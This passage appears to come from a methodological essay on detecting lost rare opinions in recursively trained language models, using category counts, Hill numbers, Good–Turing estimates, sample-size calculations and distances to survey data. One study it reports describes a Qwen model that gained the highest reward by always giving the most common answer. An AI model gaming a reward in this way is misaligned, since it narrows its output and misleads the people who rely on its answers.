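A list of categories that is too coarse hides the loss. If the evaluator merges "never" and "rarely" into "usually wrong", that category holds 10 per cent both before and after the "never" answers become "rarely". A finer list requires more outputs. Some people may answer "never" because friends deserve the truth, and others because lies tend to come out. If each reason accounts for half of the 2 per cent, the evaluator has to look for two 1 per cent categories instead of one 2 per cent category.

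Even a sensible category's count can hide losses within it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* reports an image experiment in which a classifier still labelled over a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds, although the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share.

### Errors in sorting

Few evaluators can read thousands of outputs, so a classifier usually sorts them. Suppose it recognises a true "never" with probability s and wrongly labels any other answer "never" with probability f. If the true share is p, the measured share is

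s × p + f × (1 − p).

With s = 0.99 and f = 0.01, a true share of 2 per cent gives a measured share of 2.96 per cent, and a third of the answers labelled "never" are something else. If the model stops producing "never" altogether, the measured share is still 1 per cent, so the classifier would wrongly label about four outputs in a sample of 390 as "never". Category coverage would stay at 5/5, and retention would appear to be 34 per cent instead of zero.

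This is the worst case, in which every mislabelled text is labelled "never". If the errors are spread evenly over the four wrong labels, f is only 0.25 per cent, but a large sample will still contain a few false examples. A change in the error rate between generations is more dangerous. If the classifier made no errors on generation 0 but mislabels 1 per cent of a later generation's unfamiliar prose as "never", the true share can halve while the measured share stays at 2 per cent.

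The evaluator can correct the measured share by solving the formula for p, but this requires an accurate value of f. Estimating a 1 per cent error rate to within 0.2 percentage points requires labelling about 9,900 answers by hand. It takes much less work to check only the outputs that the classifier labels "never", about 68 in a sample of 2,300, and remove the false examples. The evaluator can then check a random sample of the remaining outputs to estimate how many true examples the classifier missed.

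Free text adds another source of error, because software has to identify the categories as well as count the claims in them. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) split the answers of 27 language models into single claims and grouped claims that implied each other. According to their automated check, 13.79 per cent of the ungrouped claims they examined belonged in an existing group. Their method for splitting answers also omitted more claims than an alternative did, 0.25 per passage compared with 0.06. They preferred it because the claims it extracted were more accurate, which suited a study of overall diversity. For rare judgements, a method that omits fewer claims may be better, because an exception in a subordinate clause is easy to leave out.

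If software wrongly separates a claim from its group, the claim looks like a new category with one member. Ecologists have the same problem when an error in reading DNA looks like a new species. Because these false species inflate diversity, Chiu and Chao, in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, replace the observed number of species seen only once with an estimate.

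### Hill numbers

Once the outputs are in categories, Hill numbers summarise them as an effective number of equally common categories. For shares p and an order q, the Hill number is

(Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

Rare categories count less as the order q increases. At order 0, every category present counts as 1, so the result is the number of categories. At order 1, the result is the exponential of entropy, which is the formula's limit as q approaches 1. At order 2, it is 1/Σp², where p is each category's share. Orders 1 and 2 match the two versions of the Vendi score, which use eigenvalues instead of category shares.

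Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, gives the example of the great apes, which comprise eight species, although 99.99 per cent of individuals are human. Their Hill number is 8 at order 0 and about 1.0002 at order 2. Leinster regards neither answer as wrong, because they reflect different views of what matters.

The table gives the values for the survey. When "never" disappears here, "rarely" takes over its 2 per cent, as it might if a model softened its answers. (The Vendi scores given earlier fell further because the other four answers shared the 2 per cent in proportion.)

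| Shares in the model's output | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people's | 5 | 3.62 | 3.11 |
| "Never" at 1%, "rarely" at 9% | 5 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| "Never" absorbed by "rarely" | 4 | 3.44 | 3.08 |

Order 0 is the natural choice for rare judgements because it falls by 20 per cent when "never" vanishes, compared with 5 per cent at order 1 and 1 per cent at order 2. It carries the same information as category coverage when the list of categories is fixed. Without a list, it is the hardest of the three to estimate because the evaluator doesn't know how many categories the sample missed.

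### Estimating what the sample missed

Suppose 200 people each give a reason for their answer, and 12 of the reasons occur only once. Good–Turing estimation divides the number of reasons that occur once by the total number given, so it estimates the total probability of all unseen reasons as 12/200, or 6 per cent. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the method came from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and Good published it in 1953.

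This works because any of the 200 reasons can be treated as a new draw and compared with the other 199. Only the 12 singletons have no match, so 6 per cent of the reasons are new relative to the rest, and the next person's reason should be new about as often. Mathematically, a category with share p occurs exactly once in n draws with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Dividing by n leaves p times the chance that n − 1 draws missed the category. *Forking* (2026) states that the expected proportion of singletons in n draws exactly equals the expected unseen probability after n − 1 draws.

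The remaining probability belongs to categories already in the sample, and its estimated share is the sample coverage. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, use a more accurate estimate, which also takes account of categories that occur twice. With f1 for the number of categories seen once and f2 for the number seen twice, it is

sample coverage = 1 − (f1/n) × (n − 1)f1 / ((n − 1)f1 + 2f2).

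If 10 answers include four singletons and three pairs, Good–Turing gives coverage of 60 per cent and this formula gives 66 per cent. The difference is usually negligible in larger samples. The term "sample coverage" causes confusion, however, because *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses it for the share of categories seen, not the share of probability. A sample can easily cover 99 per cent of the probability but only half of the categories.

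Good–Turing estimation gives little information about any single answer. A sample of 100 survey responses has a 13 per cent chance of missing "never". When that happens, the other four answers almost always occur several times each, so there are no singletons and the estimated unseen probability is zero, though the true value is 2 per cent. The method is right on average and works best when there are many rare categories, some of which occur once in the sample.

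The estimate's precision is also limited. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. Under that guarantee, 10,000 answers put the estimate within about 5 percentage points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, and getting within 1 point would take about 257,000. Typical errors are much smaller. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) cites an average squared error of about 1/n for n answers, which corresponds to an error of about 1 percentage point for 10,000 answers.

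I think the method is most useful when applied to the human sample from which the evaluator draws up the list. In the example, the list of reasons lacks about 6 per cent of human reasoning by probability, and later counts can't detect the loss of a reason that was never listed. If that gap is too large, the evaluator can reduce it by interviewing more people before fixing the list.

### Comparing samples at equal coverage

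Different models can need very different numbers of outputs to reveal their range. Chao and Jost's beetle counts show a similar difference between two forest sites. The sample from regrown forest had 976 beetles from 140 species, and the sample from old-growth forest had 237 beetles from 112 species. These species counts can't be compared directly because the first sample was about four times as large. The first sample had 70 singletons and the second had 84, so the formula gives a coverage of 92.8 per cent for the regrown forest and only 64.6 per cent for the old-growth forest.

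Rarefaction corrects for unequal sample sizes by calculating what a smaller sample would have contained. A sample of 237 beetles from the regrown forest would have included an estimated 70 species, so the ranking reverses. But equal sample sizes still favour the less diverse site, because a sample of the same size represents it more completely. To compare the sites at equal coverage, we shrink the larger sample until its coverage is also 64.6 per cent. That leaves about 55 beetles of about 31 species, compared with 112 species in the old forest.

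Wright and colleagues applied the same procedure to claims, cutting each model's sample to the lowest coverage that any model reached on the topic. This suits comparisons of overall diversity at order 1 better than comparisons of rare judgements, because the smaller sample loses mainly rare content. A sample of 55 survey answers has a 33 per cent chance of missing "never" even when the model has fully preserved it. For a specific answer on a known list, the evaluator should keep all the data and compare shares directly.

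Small samples also understate entropy, and therefore the Hill number of order 1. For five categories, the shortfall is roughly 2/n nats. A sample of 40 answers therefore understates entropy by about 0.05 nats, as much as entropy falls when "rarely" absorbs "never". An evaluator who compared 40 outputs from a new model with 4,000 from an old one might report a loss of diversity when there was none.

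### Why the number of unseen categories is out of reach

A sample can be used to estimate the total probability of the categories it missed, but not how many of them there are. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's output consists of 1,000 very rare reasons, each with a share of 0.001 per cent. A sample of 1,000 outputs will contain about 10 of them, nearly all appearing only once. The same would be true if that 1 per cent consisted of 100,000 even rarer reasons, so the sample cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

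Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, showed that the same sample can fit communities with very different numbers of species. Their sample contained 26,079 bacteria from Brazilian soil, which belonged to 2,880 species. They constructed communities of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 species that all fitted the sample equally well. In each community, the rare species together made up 0.5 per cent of the bacteria.

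A popular estimator, Chao's, adds f1²/(2f2) to the number of categories seen, where f1 and f2 are the numbers of categories seen exactly once and exactly twice. For the beetles, it gives about 284 species in the regrown forest and 465 in the old one. Haegeman and colleagues interpret such figures as the lowest numbers consistent with the data. The estimator may also rank communities wrongly. In one of their simulations, it gave one community almost 10 times as many species as another, when that community really had one-twentieth as many. Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2 did not have this problem, and Haegeman and colleagues recommend them instead. However, Hill numbers avoid the problem by giving less weight to rare categories, including the rare judgements we want to measure.

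Chao and colleagues consider predictions of the number of species reliable only up to double or triple the original sample. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) nevertheless uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many new items a language model would produce if queried further, with an extra sample 100 times the size of the first. The paper proves that the predicted number of unseen items cannot exceed e^(kt/(t + 1)) times the number seen, where t is the size of the extra sample relative to the first and k is the number of frequency counts used. At t = 100, the limit is 2.7 times the number seen for k = 1 and 141 times for k = 5. The analyst's choice of k therefore caps the predicted ratio of unseen to seen items, whatever the data are.

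### How many outputs?

The calculations are simpler when the list of possible answers is fixed. An answer with a 2 per cent share appears at least once in n outputs with probability 1 − 0.98^n, which reaches 95 per cent at n = 149. Reaching the same probability takes 299 outputs for a 1 per cent answer and 2,995 for a 0.1 per cent answer, so the number required is roughly 3 divided by the share. If 149 outputs contain no "never" answers, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the share of "never" is below 2 per cent, but it may still be 1 per cent.

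Measuring a decline takes more. To compare two generations, the standard formula for the number of outputs from each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. For a fall from 2 to 1 per cent, n is 7.85 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300. For a fall from 2 per cent to zero, it is about 390. An exact calculation supports the figure of 390. If the later sample contains no "never", the earlier one must contain at least six for the difference to be significant, and a sample of 390 outputs has a 79 per cent chance of containing that many.

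Summary scores need far more data to detect the same change. The complete loss lowers entropy by 0.050 nats. The surprise of a single answer has a variance of 0.426 before the loss and 0.266 after it, so the required sample size is n = 7.85 × 0.692/0.0025, or about 2,200. The sample size for the Hill number of order 2 can be calculated the same way, using the sum of squared shares. In every case in the table, the share lost by "never" goes to "rarely".

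| Outputs needed per generation | Counting "never" | Through entropy (order 1) | Through order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" falls from 2% to 0 | 390 | 2,200 | 108,000 |
| "Never" falls from 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 21,000 | 580,000 |

So an evaluator who knows which answer to look for needs only a small fraction of the data. This advantage shrinks if the classifier is inaccurate. With the 1 per cent error rates above, direct counting takes about 790 outputs to detect complete loss and about 3,900 to detect a halving.

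If a very large sample from generation 0 measures the original share almost exactly, each later generation needs about 1,300 outputs to detect a halving, instead of 2,300. Human baselines are rarely this precise. In a survey of 1,000 people, 20 "never" answers are compatible with a true share anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. Even if the model's share were known to be exactly 1 per cent, the model could have retained anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the human share.

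The formula also assumes independent outputs, but evaluators often vary the wording of a question, and outputs from the same wording resemble one another. With 100 outputs per wording, a correlation of 0.01 between them doubles the number of outputs needed. Using more wordings with fewer outputs each avoids most of that increase.

### Watching many categories at once

Testing 100 rare categories at the 5 per cent level would produce about five false alarms even if the two models were identical. The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Detecting a halving in any one of the 100 categories then takes about 5,500 outputs per generation, compared with 2,300 for a single category. Repeating the tests over 10 generations makes 1,000 tests and raises the figure to about 7,100.

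The number of questions therefore adds more to the required sample than the correction does. Categories that answer the same question can share outputs, but each new question needs its own. With one rare answer on each of 500 moral questions, the corrected requirement is about 6,600 outputs per question, or 3.3 million per generation. An evaluator can reduce this total by screening all the questions with smaller samples and a loose threshold, then retesting the questions it flags on new outputs. Reusing the original outputs for the second test would count the same chance results twice.

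Pooling about 2,300 outputs across all the questions is enough to detect a new sampling method or filter that halves the frequency of every rare answer. Pooling does not detect random drift, because drift leaves the pooled share of rare answers near 2 per cent.

Counting the questions whose rare answer is missing is a better way to measure drift. If an evaluator collects 149 outputs on each of 50 questions (7,450 in all) and every rare answer still has its 2 per cent share, about two or three rare answers will be missing by chance. In the replacement chain described earlier, with 100 training answers per question, about 27 of the 50 would have vanished by generation 5. The difference would be clear, although the evaluator couldn't yet tell which of the missing answers were truly gone. This count is category coverage measured across questions, and it requires no more outputs per question than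 checking whether a single rare answer is present.

### Biographies in 28 professions

The most relevant experiment on breaking results down by category is *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, whose perplexity results appeared earlier. Proskurina and colleagues used 27,752 human biographies, about 990 from each of 28 professions, to train a small Qwen model. They then compared three regimes:

- In the human-only regime, the model trained repeatedly on the same human biographies.
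- In the restart regime, each model wrote new biographies, and a fresh copy of the starting model trained on them.
- In the inherited regime, each model trained on its own biographies and passed its weights on to the next round.

Each synthetic regime had a seeded version and a few-shot version. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so on average nearly half of each text was still human-written. In the few-shot version, the model was given three human-written examples and wrote a whole biography for a named profession.

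To measure bias, they showed the model held-out human biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a fixed alternative, such as physician when the correct answer was nurse. For each of the 28 professions, they subtracted the percentage of women's biographies the model classified correctly from the percentage of men's. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps, in percentage points. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human biographies.

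| Round | Human only | Restart, seeded | Restart, few-shot | Inherited, seeded | Inherited, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 17.9 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the standard signs of collapse appear. The best evidence is round 1 of the seeded restart regime, where the gap widened by over 4 points while the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, stayed at 42 per cent and perplexity hardly changed. The gap also widened in the other synthetic settings but not with human data alone.

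In the later rounds of the inherited few-shot setting, the model got worse even as the gap returned almost to its starting value. Its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80 to 72 per cent, and its MMLU score to 25 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Guessing is equally accurate for men and women, so a group gap can appear with early damage and then disappear as the damage gets worse. To distinguish this from a recovery, the evaluator has to track accuracy for each group as well as the gap.

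The human-only control is also needed to interpret the MMLU scores. After four further rounds, the control model's score had fallen to 34.6 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent in the inherited seeded setting. Most of the decline therefore came from repeated training on biographies, whether humans or models wrote them.

The gap differed widely between professions. In the inherited seeded setting, it widened in 20 professions, narrowed in seven and stayed at zero in one. Among attorneys, the advantage for men grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points, and among nurses the advantage for women grew from 8.8 to 42.8. Because the overall figure squares each profession's gap, these two account for about two thirds of its increase. The other bias tests gave conflicting results. One index doubled, while the percentage of stereotyped sentences that the model preferred ended slightly below its starting value.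 The published tables give one value per round without a margin of error, so swings of 3 or 4 points between rounds may be partly noise.

Counting professions would not have revealed these changes, because Proskurina and colleagues generated the same number of biographies for each profession in every round, which fixed category coverage at 28/28. The changes became visible only when they divided each profession by gender. Their tests also measure how well the model recognises people rather than whom it writes about.

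For the second question, an evaluator could count the men among the generated nurses, since men make up about 9 per cent of nurses in the evaluation data. Detecting a halving of that share takes about 470 nurse biographies per round, or about 950 after correcting for testing all 28 professions, and the experiment already produced about 990. The few-shot biographies would suit this count better than the seeded ones, because the human-written opening of a seeded biography often determines the person's gender.

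## How far have a model's opinions moved from people's?

Counting tracks one answer at a time, while a distance between opinion distributions combines the changes in all the answers to a question into one number. Researchers can therefore use it to compare a model with a population across hundreds of questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual procedure. Its data set, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of the public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups.

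### From a question to a distribution

The evaluator shows the model a question with its options labelled A, B, C and so on, and records the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose the five letters for the question about lying together receive 80 per cent of the probability, and the letter for "never" receives 1.6 per cent. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.8 gives the model's opinion distribution, in which "never" has 2 per cent. The human distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, weighted to correct for groups the poll reached too often or too rarely.

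Token probabilities come straight from the model, so they have no sampling error, and a fall from 2 to 1 per cent is visible in one query. Detecting the same fall by counting answers would take thousands of queries, but evaluators have to use that method if a service doesn't provide token probabilities.

Rescaling removes everything except the listed answers, so a model that refuses to answer 95 per cent of the time can still match people perfectly in the remaining 5 per cent. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compare refusal rates separately.

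The answer format also affects the results. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about gender to three models as multiple choice, as statements to rate for agreement, and as open questions. The format substantially changed their measurements and sometimes reversed rankings. Comparisons across model generations therefore need to use the same format throughout.

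### Four distances

Let p be an answer's share among people and q its share in the model's distribution. Researchers mostly use four distances:

- Total variation distance is ½ Σ |p − q|, the amount of probability that would have to change answers.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people to the model is Σ p ln(p/q), the average extra surprise when the model's distribution is used to predict people's answers. Swapping p and q gives a different number.
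- Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2, and takes the mean of the two KL divergences. It is symmetric and always finite.
- Wasserstein distance is the least probability-times-distance that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

For N ordered answers, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, give the Wasserstein distance as

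W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, for k from 1 to N − 1,

where P(k) is the share of people who gave answer k or a lower one, and Q(k) is the same share for the model. Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible value, gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1.

In case A, "never" falls from 2 per cent to 0 and "rarely" rises from 8 to 10 per cent. The cumulative shares for people are 2, 10, 40 and 85 per cent, and the model's are 0, 10, 40 and 85. Only the first pair differs, by 0.02, so the normalised distance is 0.02/4 = 0.005. In case B, "never" stays at 2 per cent, but "usually" falls from 45 to 43 per cent and "always" rises from 15 to 17. Only the last pair differs, again by 0.02.

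| Distance | Case A: "never" vanishes | "Never" falls to 1% | Case B: small swing in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wasserstein, normalised | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| KL, people to model (nats) | infinite | 0.0044 | 0.0017 |
| KL, model to people (nats) | 0.022 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.0075 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |

Total variation and Wasserstein distance each give the same value in cases A and B, so neither can distinguish a judgement disappearing completely from a small swing among popular answers. Both give a smaller value for losing half of "never" than for the swing.

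The KL divergence from people to the model separates the two cases completely, because it is infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer that people give. It separates them much less clearly when the answer only becomes rarer. The divergence is the same penalty that raises cross-entropy, and therefore perplexity, so it shares their weakness. A somewhat larger shift between popular answers raises it as much as halving the probability of "never" does.

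Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite and is about 18 times as large in case A as in case B. But a shift of about nine points from "usually" to "always" would produce the same 0.0075, so an evaluator couldn't tell from that number alone which change had happened.

### Smoothing away the infinity

A small sample of outputs can miss the answer "never" by chance, and a single infinite value that results would make the average over all questions infinite. Evaluators can avoid this by smoothing, for instance by adding a small constant to every count.

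The constant then largely determines the result. Suppose a model no longer produces "never" and its 1,000 outputs match case A exactly. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a KL divergence of 0.057 nats, and adding 1 gives 0.043. With 10,000 outputs from the same model and a constant of 0.5, the divergence is 0.10 nats. Smoothed values are comparable between generations only if the constant and the number of outputs stay fixed.

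### The case for Wasserstein distance

Survey answers often form a scale, and only the Wasserstein distance accounts for their order. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that every person answers with "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation and KL divergence are the same for both models, but on a four-point scale the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.33 for the first and 1 for the second.

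This lets the distance distinguish softening from reversal. If the people who answer "never" were replaced by more people who answer "always", the distance would be 0.02, four times its value in case A. The same property can be a drawback for rare judgements. When an uncompromising view gives way to a milder one, the answer moves only one step, so the distance gives this kind of loss the least weight.

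The distance also understates collapse. A model that answers "usually" every time has lost four of the five answers, yet its normalised distance from people is 0.17, slightly less than the 0.18 for a model that picks all five equally often. By total variation, the first model is further from people, at 0.55 compared with 0.35.

The answers to many questions have no natural order. According to Merzlyakova and colleagues, only about 40 per cent of OpinionQA's answer sets are truly ordered. Santurkar and colleagues partly allow for this by placing a final hedging option, such as "About the same", at the average position of the others. Reasons for a moral judgement usually don't form a scale, so total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence suits them better.

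### How large are real distances?

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics, the models were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The study measured similarity as 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, averaged over questions. OpenAI's davinci, which had learned only to predict text, scored 0.772 with very conservative respondents and 0.768 with very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, was further from both groups, scoring 0.661 and 0.711. It also tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden over 99 per cent approval. These models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

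Two samples of people from the same group also differ. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) estimated this difference in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* by repeatedly resampling the respondents. On OpinionQA, the Wasserstein distance between human samples averaged 0.031 over 22 US groups, compared with 0.178 between a uniform guess and the human answers, and 0.094 for their best fine-tuned model. For the question about lying, a uniform guess gives almost the same distance, 0.18, so the scales appear comparable. The complete loss of "never" changes the distance by 0.005, about a sixth of the difference between two human samples from the same group.

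### Surveys from several countries

In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-Mini's similarity score was 95.2 per cent on non-religious questions and 90.2 per cent on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6 and 89.9 per cent. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models do worse on religion. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence they report is almost the same for both kinds of question, and slightly better on religious ones for Gemini, so the conclusion depends on the choice of distance measure.

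In one of their results, a small Llama model in Taiwan had a similarity score of 0.95 but a Jensen–Shannon divergence between 0.81 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The high similarity score probably refers to non-religious questions and the high divergence to religious ones, because both can hardly be true of the same questions. A divergence of 0.81 means that at least 81 per cent of the probability has to move to different answers. Even if it all moved just one step, the scale would need about 17 answers for the normalised Wasserstein distance to be as low as 0.05, which is what a similarity of 0.95 requires.

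The results in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) show a clearer conflict. Ziaei described World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries in about 60 words each and had models predict their answers to six questions. Ziaei measured the Wasserstein distance between the predictions and the human answers, in points on the answer scale, and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the human answers.

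| Model | Correct predictions | Wasserstein distance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before post-training | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B, a post-trained version of it | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| The same Tulu model, fine-tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| The same Qwen model, rewarded for answers common among people | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

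Fine-tuning brought Tulu's answers closer to people's by Wasserstein distance, but their spread shrank from 64 to 50 per cent of the human level. Qwen's distance also fell, but its spread dropped to 21 per cent because the model could earn the highest reward by always giving the most common answer. According to Ziaei, always giving the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models, but the answers would have no spread.

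Part of this narrowing is unavoidable. People who fit the same 60-word description can give different answers, so a single best guess for each description varies less than people do. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would keep about 31 per cent of the human spread. The fine-tuned Tulu model kept 87 per cent in Great Britain but only 11 per cent in Nigeria, well below the estimate for an ideal guesser.

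Narrowing isn't inevitable either. Before post-training, Llama's opinions varied more than people's, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to the target whether it starts too low or too high.

A wider spread also does not necessarily mean that lost opinions have returned. Ziaei replaced about 5 per cent of the fine-tuned Tulu model's answers with Qwen's, which raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 and slightly lowered the Wasserstein distance. Qwen alone was right only 39 per cent of the time, so some of the added variety was probably error.

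One question in the survey asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10. The fine-tuned Tulu model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, so the Wasserstein distance equals the human average minus 1. Nigerians averaged 2.23, which gives a distance of 1.23, or 0.14 after normalisation. On OpinionQA's scale, the model would score 86 per cent for similarity to Nigerians even though it never predicted nine of the ten possible answers.

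Santurkar and colleagues stress that a close match to human opinion isn't always desirable, and few developers would want a model to defend domestic violence. But the same calculation also applies to minority views worth keeping.

A distance is therefore more informative alongside a measure of spread. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) pairs KL divergence with the absolute difference between the entropies of the model's and people's answers, after scaling both to a common range. Keeping the sign of that difference would be better, because the absolute value doesn't show whether the model's answers have become narrower or wider than people's.

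### Minorities in an average

If one question in a hundred loses its 2 per cent answer, as in case A, the average normalised Wasserstein distance rises by 0.00005. An improvement on any other question could easily cancel that out. Evaluators can keep such losses visible by publishing the distance for every question and flagging the questions where it has grown most.

Averaging over the whole population has a similar effect. Suppose everyone who answers "never" belongs to a religious community that makes up 10 per cent of the population, and 20 per cent of that community gives this answer. If the evaluator asks the model to answer as a member of the community, and the model replaces every "never" with "rarely", the distance between its answers and the community's is 0.20/4 = 0.05, ten times the distance for the whole population. Sampling error is only about three times larger, because the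 community supplies a tenth of the respondents, so the loss is easier to detect within the community.

This advantage depends on the prompt. If the evaluator compares the model's default answers with the community's, the model's share of "never" falls only from 2 per cent to zero, against 20 per cent in the community, and the distance again changes by 0.005. Santurkar and colleagues' representativeness scores for groups use default answers in this way. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) instead prompts the model with a description of each group before calculating the Wasserstein distance. That tests whether the model can portray a group when asked, an ability that one-sided post-training can itself weaken, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*

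Czolgowski and Iyasele applied this approach to 63 groups in the United States, Slovakia and China, defined by country, sex, age and education. They used one question from the World Values Survey, in which respondents rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. Some of the mismatches were large. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37 per cent answered 10, but the Polish model Bielik answered 5 in 90 per cent of its attempts to portray them. The normalised Wasserstein distance was 0.365.

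Smaller losses would be hard to establish with these data. The 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.30 wide for groups of around 10 respondents and just under 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. Even the tenfold signal from the imagined community would be hard to measure precisely in most real groups.

Their attempt to fix the mismatch also shows why the other groups need monitoring. They fine-tuned Bielik on the answers that its five worst-matched groups had given to other survey questions. The misfit fell by 16.8 per cent, and all five groups improved. But the worst-matched groups were then completely different, with older Chinese people replacing older Americans. An evaluator who tracked only the original five would have reported a success without seeing this change.

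Breaking results down by demographic group helps only if the people who hold the rare judgement are concentrated in one group. People who reject all lying may be spread evenly across ages, countries and levels of education. About 2 per cent of each group would then hold that view, and the breakdown would not help. Grouping respondents by their answers to related moral questions might work better than grouping them by age or sex.

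### Topics and perspectives in free text

Free text has no fixed list of answers, so researchers first have to sort it into views. They can then check whether every reasonable view is present (Overton pluralism) or whether each view is as common as it is among people (distributional pluralism). Sorensen and colleagues proposed both terms in 2024. In case A, the model fails the Overton test because one of the five answers is missing, but it comes close to passing the distributional test. A model that gave each answer 20 per cent of the time would pass the Overton test but fail the distributional one.

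*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) applies both tests to reviews of 100 books on Goodreads. All the human reviews date from 2017 or earlier, so language models can't have written them. For each book, the researchers split 1,000 reviews into sentences, converted the sentences to embeddings and grouped them into clusters that roughly correspond to topics, such as the plot or the writing style. They then counted each review's sentences in each topic and used these counts to group the reviews into five clusters, which they call perspectives.

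Each model wrote 100 reviews per book. The table shows the percentage of human clusters that appeared at least once in those reviews, with a plain prompt and with prompts that gave the model a different persona for each review.

| Model | Topics, plain prompt | Topics, personas | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 50.4 |
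| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 33.8 |

Held-out human reviews covered 97.6 per cent of the perspectives. With personas, Gemini covered nearly every topic but only about a third of the perspectives. Ranking the five models with personas by topic coverage gives the exact reverse of ranking them by perspective coverage. With only five models, the reversal may be a coincidence, but topic coverage is clearly no substitute for perspective coverage.

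The divergences were much less informative. With personas, the squared Jensen–Shannon values for perspectives ranged only from 0.065 to 0.075 across the models, although each model missed roughly half or more of the perspectives. This resembles case A. Human reviews were spread very unevenly over the five clusters, so a model could miss the smaller ones and still produce a similar overall distribution.

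The perspectives need cautious interpretation. Majer and colleagues counted sentences instead of using proportions, so their clusters may partly separate long reviews from short ones. A model whose reviews are all about the same length could miss clusters for that reason alone. The topic clusters can also mix opposite opinions, as in one example the researchers show where praise and criticism ended up together. A model could therefore cover a topic while expressing only one side. The results establish a large difference between the mix of topics in individual human and generated reviews, but they are weaker evidence on whether particular judgements are missing.

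For moral questions, the reasons matter as much as the topics. *Argument Collapse* (2026) comes closer to capturing those reasons by measuring the diversity of arguments, supporting reasons and rhetorical structure in long essays. An evaluator could apply both tests of pluralism to the reasons people give for answering "never", and have human readers check that each cluster of reasons contains only one position.

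### Has anyone followed these distances through a chain?

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tracked the gap between models' and people's survey answers across generations of recursively trained models. The comparisons above concern separate models, or one model before and after a particular kind of training.

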